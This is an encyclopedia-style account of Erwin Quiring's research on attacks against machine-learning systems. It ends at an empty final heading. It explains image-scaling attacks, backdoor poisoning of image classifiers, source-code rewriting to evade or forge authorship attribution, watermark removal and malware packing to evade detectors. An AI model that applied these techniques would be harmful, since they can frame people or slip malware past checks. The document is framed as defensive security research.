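# Erwin Quiring: career and research on the security of machine learning

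## Studies and first research on watermarks and cameras (2010–2018)

Erwin Quiring is a German computer scientist who works on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. His main papers concern source code rewritten to hide its author, images whose content changes when software shrinks them, and recurring errors in research that applies machine learning to computer security. He received his doctorate from TU Braunschweig in 2021 and has since moved from university research into consulting.

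### Education and the move to Braunschweig

Quiring began studying at the University of Münster in October 2010. He completed a bachelor's degree in information systems in March 2013 and a master's in computer science in September 2015, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Dr. Erwin Quiring*, a profile of him as a former member of a research group. Innsbruck probably hosts the profile because Rainer Böhme, who supported his early research, became a professor there in March 2015, according to the University of Münster's *IT Security Research Group*. For most of his time in Münster, Quiring also worked as a student assistant in the information systems department. He won two student prizes there, the Hays-AlumniUM bachelor award and a special award for the best empirical work.

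From March to July 2015, Quiring was a visiting scholar at the State University of New York at Binghamton, where Matthias Kirchner supervised his master's thesis. The profile also lists a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service for a research exchange. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (2021), Quiring wrote that this experience had encouraged him to start a doctorate. He also thanked Böhme and Pascal Schöttle for making research possible while he was a student.

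In November 2015 he became a research assistant at the Institute of Computer Science in Göttingen. Konrad Rieck, later his doctoral supervisor, ran a research group in Göttingen before moving it to TU Braunschweig, and the group's current page lists both universities as earlier homes (TU Berlin, *Machine Learning and Security*). The group most likely moved in the winter of 2015 or the spring of 2016. A system administrator started work in April 2016 at the Institute of System Security, which Rieck headed in Braunschweig (TU Braunschweig, *Frank Rust*), and a notice for a talk on 10 May already gives Braunschweig as Rieck's university (TU Braunschweig, *Erinnerung*, 2016).

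### What the attacker changes and what the model sees

Most of Quiring's research depends on a distinction between the objects a learning system receives and the numbers its model processes. In his dissertation, he illustrated this distinction with a seven-line C function named foo that computes a factorial.

The file with this function belongs to the problem space, the set of real objects that a system may receive, such as program files or photographs. A model cannot process a file directly, so the system splits the text into words and counts how often each word on a fixed list occurs. For the list *foo*, *return*, *typedef*, *int*, *long*, the file becomes the vector (2, 2, 0, 3, 0). Such vectors make up the feature space. The mapping is the processing that turns a file into a vector, and it often includes a preparatory step, such as expanding macros in code or scaling a photograph to a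 fixed size.

A classifier then works on the vector alone. In authorship attribution, for example, the task is to identify who wrote a piece of source code from its style. The classifier gives every candidate programmer a score, and the system returns the name with the highest score. Geometrically, the classifier divides the feature space into one region per programmer, with a decision boundary between neighbouring regions.

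An attacker who wants the system to return the wrong name can edit the file, but the model receives only the five counts. Renaming *foo* throughout lowers the first count from 2 to 0 without changing what the program does. Adding the harmless line "typedef int number;" raises the count for *typedef* to 1 but also the count for *int* to 4, which the attacker may not want. Moving the declaration of the variable *b* below the *if* statement changes the file but not the vector. If some combination of edits makes the system return the wrong name, the edited file is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it.

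Converting a feature vector back into a program is harder. An attacker may calculate which counts would fool the classifier, but there may be no working program with those counts. Quiring gives the example of an attack that calls for more opening brackets than closing ones. Digital photographs are an exception because their pixels often serve directly as features, so any vector within the permitted range of values is also an image.

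The danger of an attack depends on the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the example, the attacker wants the classifier to output a different name and can rewrite the source as long as the program still works. In a white-box setting, the attacker also knows the classifier, its features and its training data, whereas in a black-box setting the attacker can only submit files and see the classifier's output.

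### Watermarks, camera fingerprints and ultrasonic beacons

Quiring's first research on attackers dealt with images. A digital watermark is a hidden signal in a medium, such as a photograph, that lets someone check its origin later with a detector. An attacker with unlimited access to the detector can use it to remove the watermark. In a sensitivity attack, the attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the image and observes when the detector's answer changes from "marked" to "unmarked". From these changes in the answer, the attacker learns where the detector's boundary lies and how to cross it with little damage to the image.

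One existing defence makes a watermark detector give random answers in a zone around its threshold. Another uses an irregular, "non-parametric" boundary that no simple formula describes. Both have a weakness, because an attacker can exploit the outer edge of the random zone and the reliable answers that the irregular boundary still gives. In *On the combination of randomized thresholds and non-parametric boundaries* (2014), Quiring and Schöttle built a detector with a random zone whose outer edges are irregular, and tested it against two known attacks. The combination protected the watermark better than an irregular boundary alone and about as well as a random zone alone. Its advantage over the random zone is therefore limited to blocking attacks on the outer edge.

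The work with Kirchner concerned cameras. Each camera's sensor leaves a faint noise pattern, its fingerprint, in every picture, which lets investigators link a photograph to a camera. A forger can abuse this by estimating the fingerprint from pictures the camera's owner has published and adding it to another image, so that the owner appears to have taken it. An existing defence, the triangle test, looks for traces of the owner's public pictures in the suspect image. In a later paper on the same problem, Quiring (2019) and his co-authors pointed out that this test detects the fraud only afterwards and may require a search through every image the owner has ever shared.

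Quiring and Kirchner (2015), in *Fragile Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification*, instead relied on the owner having uncompressed originals while the forger has only JPEG files. JPEG compression damages fine, high-frequency detail, so only the owner can produce the "fragile" high-frequency part of the fingerprint. They tested this on 6,390 uncompressed images from seven Nikon cameras. For the camera with the most pictures, a forger with 4,648 JPEG files of quality 90 could estimate the whole fingerprint with a correlation of 0.48 to the true one, but the correlation was only 0.05 for one selection of high frequencies. With files of quality 100, the same selection gave 0.53. Quiring and Kirchner therefore limited their claim of highly reliable detection to owners who share no high-quality images with the public.

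At Braunschweig, Quiring joined a study of tracking by sound led by his officemate, Daniel Arp. Some companies emit signals between 18 and 20 kHz, which most adults cannot hear, and phone apps pick them up through the microphone. *Bat in the Mobile* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2016) was a first version of the study, published as a technical report. The final version, *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2017), identified 234 Android applications that listen for such signals in the background without the user's knowledge, compared with six known in April 2015. The team also detected signals in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities. It found none in television streams from seven countries, though streaming compression may have removed them.

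### Forgotten Siblings

The earlier work on watermarks became useful for machine learning in *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018). They argued that the watermarking and machine learning research communities had developed similar attacks and defences in parallel without noticing. They had posted an earlier version in March 2017 as *Fraternal Twins*.

An image of *N* pixels is a point in a space of *N* dimensions, just as the program file above became a point in a space of word counts. A classifier *f* assigns one of two labels to each point. A watermark detector *g* does the same with the labels "marked" and "unmarked", so watermark detection is a special case of classification. A classifier has to fit its boundary to training data, while the designer of a watermark has more freedom, but this difference matters little to an attacker who can only submit points and read labels.

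The most direct attack moves a given point across the boundary with as small a change as possible. Against a classifier, the attacker looks for the smallest change *t*, measured by *d*(*t*), for which *f*(*x* + *t*) = *y*\*, where *x* is the original input and *y*\* the label the attacker wants. The problem has the same form against a watermark, where the attacker starts from a marked image *x̃* and looks for the smallest *t* for which *g*(*x̃* + *t*) is "unmarked". Machine-learning researchers call this attack evasion and the result an adversarial example, while watermark researchers call it an oracle attack.

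An attacker may also want to learn the decision boundary itself. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of *f* and tries to reduce the share of inputs on which the two disagree to zero. The counterpart in watermarking is watermark estimation, in which the attacker reconstructs the hidden pattern from the detector's outputs. This is the more serious threat to a watermark because someone who knows the pattern can remove it cleanly and also add it to other images.

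Defences in machine learning and watermarking also correspond, although the two fields had not advanced equally far. Researchers in both had spread the decision over several classifiers or detectors, each using a random subset of the features or pixels. Watermark researchers had already shown that an attacker can get around this by using a surrogate for the real decision boundary, and Quiring and colleagues advised machine-learning researchers to take that attack into account. Watermarking also had stateful defences, which monitor the sequence of queries for signs of a search for the boundary. According to the paper, nobody had yet examined these defences in adversarial machine learning.

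The analogy between watermarking and machine learning has limits. A watermark defence that introduces a completely new boundary may be useless for a classifier, whose boundary must still separate the training data. The white-box setting does not carry over either, because an attacker who knows the original image or the watermark has already succeeded. Some attacks exist in only one field, such as averaging many images to isolate a common watermark, or poisoning a learning model by manipulating part of its training data. The formulas also assume that the attacker can submit *x* + *t*. That holds for pixels but often not for the word counts of a program, a problem that became the main subject of the dissertation.

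Three experiments used the correspondence. One was an attack on Broken Arrows, a watermarking scheme from a public contest. Quiring and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the detector, then altered images until the network no longer recognised the watermark. They removed the watermark from all 250 test images, with an average image quality comparable to results from the contest. The attacker needs no detailed knowledge of the scheme but does need many images. The training set held 40,000, half of them marked with the same key. *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking* (Quiring and Rieck, 2018) developed this attack further.

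The other two experiments transferred defences. The first applied the "1½-class" classifier from machine learning to watermark detection. Attack images often look implausible, for instance because the attacker has set many pixels to a constant value. The new detector therefore has a second component, which learns how the marked image ordinarily varies under compression, denoising or a change of brightness. If a submitted image lies too far from these variations, the detector answers at random. Quiring and colleagues ran the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, a strong oracle attack, on 50 images. Without the defence, it removed every watermark. With the distance threshold at 0.31 or 0.46 it still succeeded in 6 per cent of cases, and at 0.23 or below in none. Stricter thresholds can also reject harmless images. The false-positive rate was zero down to 0.18, then 0.14 per cent at 0.12 and 4.47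 per cent at 0.02. Thresholds of 0.18 and 0.23 therefore stopped the attack in every case with no false positives, though the test used only one attack, which nobody had adapted to the defence. Quiring, Arp and Rieck also conceded in the earlier version, *Fraternal Twins* (2017), that unfamiliar distortions could trigger false alarms.

They chose decision trees for the transfer in the other direction. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a "leaf" for each combination of answers. A known attack copies such a tree from an online service. It uses confidence scores to tell the leaves apart and finds the edges of each leaf by repeatedly halving the search range, so many of its queries fall close to a boundary. The defence, borrowed from watermark detectors, sets a margin along every boundary and records the ratio of queries inside it, averaged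 over all leaves. It reports an attack when this ratio exceeds 0.3. The ratio for legitimate query sequences never exceeded 0.2 in the five datasets.

| Dataset | Leaves (average) | Queries to copy the whole tree, no defence | Share copied before blocking | Share copied with 40 cover queries per attack query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 20% | 46% |
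| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 11% | 11% |

The defence worked well against the original attack for all five trees. If the service returned random answers instead of blocking the attacker, the attack continued to a limit of a million queries, but the attacker learned nothing more. The last column shows the results for an adaptive attacker who mixes in random "cover" queries to keep the ratio low. Quiring and colleagues wrote that even this attacker could not extract the whole tree, but their figures show full extraction for Iris, the smallest tree.

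Leaked training data weakens the defence much more. An attacker who knew a tenth of the data and used it for 40 cover queries per attack query copied between 29 and 76 per cent of the leaves. The share rose to at least 85 per cent with 30 per cent of the data and at least 94 per cent with 40 per cent, and the College tree had the lowest share both times. With half of the data, the attacker recovered all five trees completely. The margin therefore protects a service mainly against attackers who know little about its training data.

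## Doctoral research on disguised source code and image scaling (2019–2021)

In his dissertation, Quiring argued that researchers had studied attacks on machine learning mostly in the feature space, where inputs are represented as numbers, so the attacks' effect on real systems was unclear. Attackers have to alter real files or photographs, and the conversion of these into features may have weaknesses of its own. Quiring studied changes to real files in a 2019 paper on source code, and the conversion in a 2020 paper on image scaling. He added the comparison with watermarking from "Forgotten Siblings" as a third part.

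He submitted the dissertation in July 2021 and defended it on 15 October. Konrad Rieck and University College London's Lorenzo Cavallaro examined it. In September 2022, the Institute of System Security at TU Braunschweig announced that the dissertation had won the "KI Talente 2022" award. Lower Saxony's economics ministry gives this award every year for excellent theses on AI at the state's universities, according to L3S (2022), a research centre in Hanover that also had a winner that year.

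### Why some vectors have no program

One of the attribution systems that Quiring attacked used more than word counts. It also parsed each file into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the file's statements nest, and counted the pairs of neighbouring elements. An attack calculated on these counts may require a pair that the programming language's grammar forbids, as with the unmatched brackets mentioned earlier. Even if a suitable file exists, the attacker has no general method for reconstructing it from the counts.

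Working in the other direction is also difficult. In the factorial function, for example, moving the declaration of the variable *b* down to the line that assigns its value changes several features at once, including the count for *b* and part of the syntax tree. Attribution systems also weight the counts by how common each feature is, so one edit can affect many features. An attacker therefore has to edit real programs and observe how the system responds.

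### Rewriting code to hide its author

In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Quiring, Maier and Rieck automated this process. Their attacker can submit code and read the score for every candidate author, but does not know the features, the learning algorithm or the training data. The rewritten program has to behave as before and look plausible to a programmer. They ruled out changes to layout, such as indentation, because these are too easy. A classifier that used only layout identified 27.5 per cent of programmers, and a standard formatting tool reduced this to 4.5 per cent.

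The attack uses 36 rewriting rules. One turns a *for* loop into a *while* loop. Another replaces the C++ output command *cout* with the older *printf*, using each variable's type to determine the required format. Other rules rename variables, change *int* to the larger type *long*, or move the body of a loop into a new function.

The attack chooses among the rules using Monte-Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. The original file is the root of the tree, and each branch applies one rule. The search tries sequences of up to five rules, submits the resulting files and records the scores along each path. It divides its attempts between promising branches and rarely tried ones. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the first step with the best average score and starts again from there. A single edit often leaves the score unchanged, so a search that looks only one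 step ahead tends to get stuck.

Quiring and his co-authors tested the attack on 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. The files came from 204 programmers who had all solved the same eight problems, so differences between them mostly reflected style. They attacked a system by Caliskan and colleagues, which analyses words and syntax, and one by Abuhamad and colleagues, which uses a neural network on words alone. Before the attack, the systems identified the right programmer in 90.4 and 88.4 per cent of cases. The attack succeeded against 99 per cent of these correct attributions, reducing accuracy to about 1 per cent. In most cases it added, changed or removed fewer than five lines, and the files averaged 74 lines.

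Imitating a particular person was harder. The team took 20 programmers and tried to pass off each one's code as the work of each of the others. When the attack could copy variable names and similar habits from two other files by the target, it succeeded in 77 per cent of cases against the Caliskan system and 81 per cent against the Abuhamad system. Without those files, the rates were 71 and 69 per cent. In one case, four kinds of change were enough: a new type name, a *while* loop in place of a *for* loop, a declaration moved out of the loop, and *printf* in place of *cout*. When the attacker could not query the Caliskan system and practised on a substitute model instead, the attack still worked in 52 per cent of cases. Quiring and colleagues concluded that a malware author could use such forgeries to incriminate someone else.

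The evidence that the code stays equivalent and plausible is weaker. Every rewritten program gave the right output on the contest's test files, but one rule replaces a C++ string with a fixed-size array, which a long enough input would overflow. Fifteen students and professionals each judged whether six files were original or modified. They were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, but 90 judgements are too few to show that people cannot spot the changes.

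### The limits of anonymous code

Neither attribution system had seen rewritten code during training. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the attribution system adapts. This time the programmer is the one who needs protection, for example as a developer of anti-censorship software in a repressive country. It is not enough for the system to rank someone else first, because the true author may still stand out in second place. Horlboge and his co-authors call a program *k*-anonymous if the system gives the true author exactly the same confidence value as at least *k* − 1 other people.

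They proved that no general tool can guarantee this against every possible attribution method. Suppose such a tool existed, and two people gave it programs that behave identically. If the rewritten versions differed, someone could build an attribution method that looks for that difference, so the tool would have to produce the same text for both. It would still produce different texts for programs that behave differently, because it preserves behaviour. Comparing the texts would then reveal whether any two programs are equivalent, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. The proof does not rule out protection against particular attribution methods.

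The team tested practical protection against authorship attribution on 240 C files by 30 programmers. They compared the 2019 imitation attack with a tool that normalises style and with two obfuscators, Stunnix and Tigress, which make code hard for people to read. The table gives the share of files attributed to the right author. Guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

| Protection | Caliskan system, not retrained | Caliskan system, retrained | Abuhamad system, not retrained | Abuhamad system, retrained |
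|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | – | 75% | – |
| Normalised style | 20% | 53% | 15% | 53% |
| Imitated style | 12% | 69% | 5% | 56% |
| Stunnix | 37% | 63% | 39% | 50% |
| Tigress | 3% | 25% | 3% | 12% |

Once the Caliskan system had been trained on imitated code, the 2019 method no longer lowered its accuracy. This result, like the other retraining results for imitation and normalisation, comes from a test set with both original and rewritten files. Tigress withstood retraining best, but it left clues such as the length of text strings and the number of parameters in function calls. After Horlboge and colleagues removed these clues step by step, accuracy fell to 7 and 6 per cent. This required access to the attribution systems, which a programmer trying to stay anonymous would rarely have.

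All these tools follow fixed rules. Rieck's group has since started using large language models to rewrite code, and it presented a paper on "shape-shifting malicious code" in June 2026, according to its news page, Machine Learning and Security.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

The problem of impossible vectors is largely absent from digital photographs, but most image classifiers accept only one input size, so software has to shrink larger photographs first. VGG19, a widely used neural network, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels.

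A 2,240 × 2,240 photograph of a cat contains about five million pixels. To shrink each side tenfold, nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, copies one pixel from every 10 × 10 block and ignores the other 99. An attacker who knows which 50,176 pixels the software will copy can replace them with the pixels of a small picture of a dog. A person looking at the full-size image still sees a cat, because 99 per cent of it is unchanged, but the classifier receives a complete picture of a dog. This image-scaling attack requires no knowledge of the classifier and would work even if the classifier could resist adversarial examples.

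Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) discovered the attack and described it in *Seeing is Not Believing*. It worked against commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though these services did not disclose how they scaled images.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why it works. Most scaling methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average over a small window of the original, called the kernel. If the kernel is narrower than the distance from one window to the next, the method skips the pixels in between. For a square image, the share *r* of pixels that affect the result is at most

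*r* ≤ σ² / β²

where σ is the width of the kernel and β the factor by which each side shrinks. In the cat example β is 10 and σ is 1, so *r* is at most 1 in 100. The limit is 4 in 100 for bilinear scaling with a kernel width of 2, and 16 in 100 for bicubic scaling with a width of 4. The attacker can reduce the share further by choosing a larger photograph.

OpenCV and TensorFlow, two popular software libraries, fix the kernel widths at 1, 2 and 4, while Pillow widens the kernel as β grows for every method except nearest-neighbour. As a result, the 36 participants in a study overlooked most hidden pictures scaled with OpenCV and TensorFlow once β exceeded 5, but always noticed those scaled with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

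### Two defences and their tests

The first defence is to use a scaling method that uses every pixel. Area scaling, which all three libraries offer, averages each block, so an attacker has to change much of the block to control the result. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against it. One made small changes to all pixels in a block, while the other set as few pixels as possible to the highest or lowest value. Both made the classifier recognise the hidden picture every time, but this picture was also visible in every full-size image. The second attack changed around half of the pixels in most images and never fewer than 28 per cent.

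The attacker did better when free to choose the original photograph that most resembled the hidden picture. The first attack then averaged 16 decibels on a standard scale of image similarity. The team counted an attack as a failure below 15 decibels, so their verdict in this case depends on their observation that the hidden picture was still visible.

After area scaling, traces of the attack remain in the small image, and the classifier does not always recognise the original content. The second defence therefore repairs the photograph before scaling. A filter finds each pixel that the scaling method will use and replaces it with the median of the surrounding pixels, leaving out others that the attacker may have altered. An attacker has to change about half of the surrounding pixels to control the median.

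The median filter stopped every standard attack and restored the original classification in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. A faster version, which picks a random neighbour instead of the median, restored between 88 and 98 per cent. Attackers who knew about the median filter had little success until they could change 40 per cent of the pixels in each window, and changing 20 per cent already left clear traces. Quiring and his co-authors proved that no attack on the filter needs fewer changes than theirs, but the proof assumes that windows do not overlap. Because the real filter uses overlapping windows, the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

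Later papers questioned these defences. *Decamouflage* (2020) objected that they were incompatible with existing scaling methods and reduced image quality, and proposed detecting the attacks instead. The compatibility objection applies more to area scaling than to the median filter, which runs before any scaling method. The concern about image quality has some basis, since the filter changed the classification of about 1 per cent of unmodified images. The 2020 tests of the defences also considered only attackers who wanted a particular picture to appear after scaling. An attacker could instead exploit the scaling step as part of an adversarial example against the classifier, and *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) treats the scaling step and the classifier as targets within one system.

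### Hidden training data and detection

In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) applied the attack to training data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small mark to some training images so that the classifier learns to associate the mark with a chosen label. Anyone who checks the images may notice the mark, but an image-scaling attack hides it until the training software shrinks them. The attacker can later display the mark openly, for instance on a traffic sign.

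Neither of the 2020 defences reveals that someone has tampered with an image, which matters to anyone who wants to check a public image collection. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares two ways to detect such tampering. The first relies on the regular spacing of the altered pixels, which produces peaks when software breaks the image down into waves of different frequencies. An earlier method counted such peaks, but ordinary photographs can have them too. The new method calculates where an attack would produce peaks and checks only those places. The second way is to examine both the pixels that the scaling method will use and the untouched ones around them.

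Both approaches detected 99 to 100 per cent of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When the attack changed only a small area, as with a backdoor mark, frequency analysis detected 90 per cent and pixel analysis at least 75 per cent. However, frequency analysis failed against attackers who adapted to the detector, while pixel analysis remained effective. Quiring and colleagues therefore recommended using both methods together.

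### The 2020 malware contest

Quiring's team also combined different defences for a contest organised by Microsoft, where independent attackers tried to get malicious Windows programs past each entry. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes their winning system, PEberus. Under the rules, a defence had to detect at least 90 per cent of ordinary malware, raise false alarms on no more than 1 per cent of harmless files and decide within five seconds. The attackers received 50 malicious programs, which they could alter as long as the programs still worked. For each file they submitted, they learned only whether the defence had classified it as malware.

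PEberus classified a file as malware if any one of its components flagged it, so an edit that got past one component could still trigger another. Attackers often paste text from harmless programs into parts of a file that Windows never executes. Some components checked these unused areas directly. Another component was a model in which added content could only raise the malware score, so harmless text could not compensate for malicious code. Four other models used different features or training data, and a set of signatures covered well-known malware. PEberus also compared new files with those it had already flagged, a stateful defence of the kind Quiring had described in watermarking.

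Under this rule, false alarms from the components add up. To stay below the limit, the team stored only files that PEberus classified as malware, although a record of all submissions might have exposed more attempts to probe the system.

Of the working programs that the five attackers submitted, 23 per cent evaded PEberus, 58 per cent evaded the second-placed defence and 94 per cent evaded the organisers' baseline. Quiring and colleagues did not measure how much each component of PEberus contributed to this result.

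One attacker, the team "needforspeed", got all 50 programs past PEberus. The team, which had also built the second-placed defence, encrypted each malicious program and packed it inside another program that unpacked it when run. PEberus could not recognise the hidden code because it examined files without running them, partly due to the five-second limit. Another attacker succeeded with 18 per cent of the files by adding self-signed certificates, while an automated search that pasted in harmless content failed every time. Most attackers tried to defeat the file analysis and made little use of weaknesses in the learning models, so the contest was only a limited test of PEberus against adversarial machine learning.

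## A study of common errors in machine learning for security (from 2020)

Towards the end of his doctorate, Quiring worked on a study of pitfalls, which are recurring errors in the design or evaluation of machine-learning research that distort its results even when nobody attacks the system. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) posted the first version of *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* in October 2020 and revised it in November 2021. The final version appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award.

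Quiring wrote the paper with Daniel Arp, Feargus Pendlebury, Alexander Warnecke, Fabio Pierazzi, Christian Wressnegger, Lorenzo Cavallaro and Konrad Rieck. They did not state who did which part. *Cybersecurity under scrutiny* (2022), a press release from the Berlin AI research institute BIFOLD, credits the institute's researchers at TU Berlin with leading the work, and Arp was the first author. Quiring probably contributed to the case study on authorship attribution, which uses the same program files as his 2019 attack.

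### The ten pitfalls

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) grouped the pitfalls by the stage of a study at which they arise. The last column shows how many of the 30 papers they reviewed received the label "present" for each pitfall, excluding those labeled "partly present".

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | "Present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system will meet in practice | 60% |
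| Collecting data | Label inaccuracy | Some examples have wrong or unstable labels | 10% |
| Design and training | Data snooping | The model learns from information that it would not have in practice | 57% |
| Design and training | Spurious correlations | The model relies on incidental patterns instead of solving the task | 20% |
| Design and training | Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune the system's settings on the test data | 10% |
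| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | Researchers do not compare the system with simpler or existing methods | 20% |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figures hide what matters in use, such as false alarms | 33% |
| Evaluation | Base rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret the figures | 10% |
| Deployment | Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss practical limits | 47% |
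| Deployment | Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

Data snooping takes several forms, some of them hard to notice. Researchers may use the test data to choose features, or calculate word weights from the whole dataset before setting the test data aside. They may also train a malware detector on programs newer than those in the test set. Biased parameter selection is a special case of data snooping. Arp and colleagues listed it separately because it easily inflates results, although tuning on a separate set of data is enough to prevent it.

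An example illustrates the base rate fallacy. Suppose that a network records a million events, 100 of which are attacks, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but also flags 1 per cent of harmless events. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless events. Arp and colleagues used a less extreme example, with 100 harmless events for every attack, in which the same detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They recommended reporting both precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches.

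### Thirty papers and their authors

To find out how common the pitfalls were, the team looked through ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences. They chose 30 that used machine learning prominently and covered many topics, from malware and network intrusion to ad blocking. The sample included the papers on the two attribution systems that Quiring had attacked in 2019, as well as two papers by members of the team. One presented Drebin, an Android malware detector that Arp and Rieck had helped to develop. The other, by Pendlebury, Pierazzi, Cavallaro and others, was about bias in malware experiments.

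Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently and then discussed it in the presence of a third. When in doubt, they chose the milder label. They changed their criteria twice along the way and each time reassessed the papers they had already reviewed. Before the discussions, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

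Every paper had at least three pitfalls, including the paper on bias in malware experiments. With partial cases included, sampling bias affected 90 per cent of the papers and data snooping 73 per cent. Inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate performance measures each affected more than half. Only 17 per cent of papers fully met the description of an inappropriate threat model, so that figure depends heavily on whether partial cases count. Across all pitfalls, the papers discussed the problem in just 22 per cent of cases.

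The team then surveyed 135 researchers whose papers had been reviewed. Replies came from 49 of them, representing 13 of the 30 papers, though those who disliked the findings may have been less likely to respond. Of the 49, 48 agreed that the study helped to raise awareness, and all accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall. On average, they saw 2.77 pitfalls in their work, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. Their answers about individual pitfalls matched the reviewers' findings 63 per cent of the time. Arp and colleagues took the mismatches as a sign that researchers lack a shared understanding of the pitfalls. For example, 44 per cent of respondents were undecided on whether data snooping is easy to avoid.

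### How much the errors change results

Because a common pitfall may still do little harm, the team ran four case studies to measure how particular pitfalls affect published methods.

The first example concerned Android malware. AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps, draws on Google Play, Chinese app stores and other sources. About 80 per cent of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70 per cent of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese stores. Researchers who overlook this may train a detector on harmless apps from one store and malware from another.

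Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to the first and 1,000 from Google Play to the second. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, first with the features of Drebin and then with those of another detector, Opseqs.

| Measure | Drebin, mixed stores | Drebin, Google Play only | Opseqs, mixed stores | Opseqs, Google Play only |
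|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

Recall fell much more than accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that labelled every app harmless would be right for 10,000 of the 11,000 apps, or 91 per cent. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Even the lower figures are probably too high, since the team ignored the age of the apps.

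The second case study examined VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Its dataset contained 39,757 code snippets, about a quarter of them vulnerable. Some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. A size of 32 appeared 116 times, 115 of them in safe snippets. The team calculated which parts of the code most influenced the network, and these were often brackets, commas and the placeholders that stand for numbers. They then trained a much simpler model that uses only sequences of three code elements. With false alarms at 2.9 per cent, it detected 96.3 per cent of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8 per cent for VulDeePecker, and it was 18 times smaller.

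VulDeePecker also replaces the numbers in a program with placeholders and cuts each snippet to 50 elements. This can make it impossible to tell how large a buffer is and whether the data fit into it, in which case no model could reliably classify the code as vulnerable or not.

A simple baseline also did better in the case study on network intrusion. Kitsune, a detector made of 13 small neural networks, calculates 115 features for every data packet. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in ten-second windows and raises an alarm when the number is unusually high or low. They used recorded traffic from a small network during an infection with Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. With no false alarms, the rule caught 99.6 per cent of the malicious packets and Kitsune 87.3 per cent. The attack was easy to spot in this recording because all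 ordinary traffic seemed to stop when it began. The team therefore argued only that this dataset could not justify such a complex system. They did not claim that packet counts would detect Mirai in a real network, or that Kitsune would fail against other attacks.

The remaining case study used the contest programs from Quiring's 2019 attack. Many participants had pasted a personal template into all their files, including code they never used. When the team removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of both attribution systems fell by 48 per cent. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6 and 7 per cent below the original level. The systems had thus relied heavily on the templates but could also identify programmers without them. The pre-attack accuracy reported in the 2019 paper was therefore probably somewhat too high as well.

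### Recommendations and limits

Most of the recommendations follow from these cases. Researchers should set the test data aside early, respect chronological order, and compare their systems with simple models and with methods that don't use machine learning. Explanation methods can reveal whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the name of an app store. Researchers should also state a precise threat model and assume an attacker who adapts to the system, preferably one who knows how it works.

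Existing tools can repair some errors. In one test, the team reversed 9.7 per cent of the labels in Drebin's training data. A cleaning method found 84 per cent of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.2 per cent of the correct ones. Sampling bias is harder to remove because representative data may not exist. In that case, the team suggested testing on several datasets separately. When they did this for three app stores, Drebin's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.807 to 0.879, compared with 0.885 on a random mixture from the whole collection.

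Arp and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of 30 papers was not free from bias. A single paper also changes each percentage by more than three points, so the percentages are better evidence that the pitfalls are widespread than of their exact frequency in security research. Arp and colleagues took the case studies from fields in which they had published, which they considered acceptable because the case studies were meant to show that pitfalls can affect results.

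### The magazine versions

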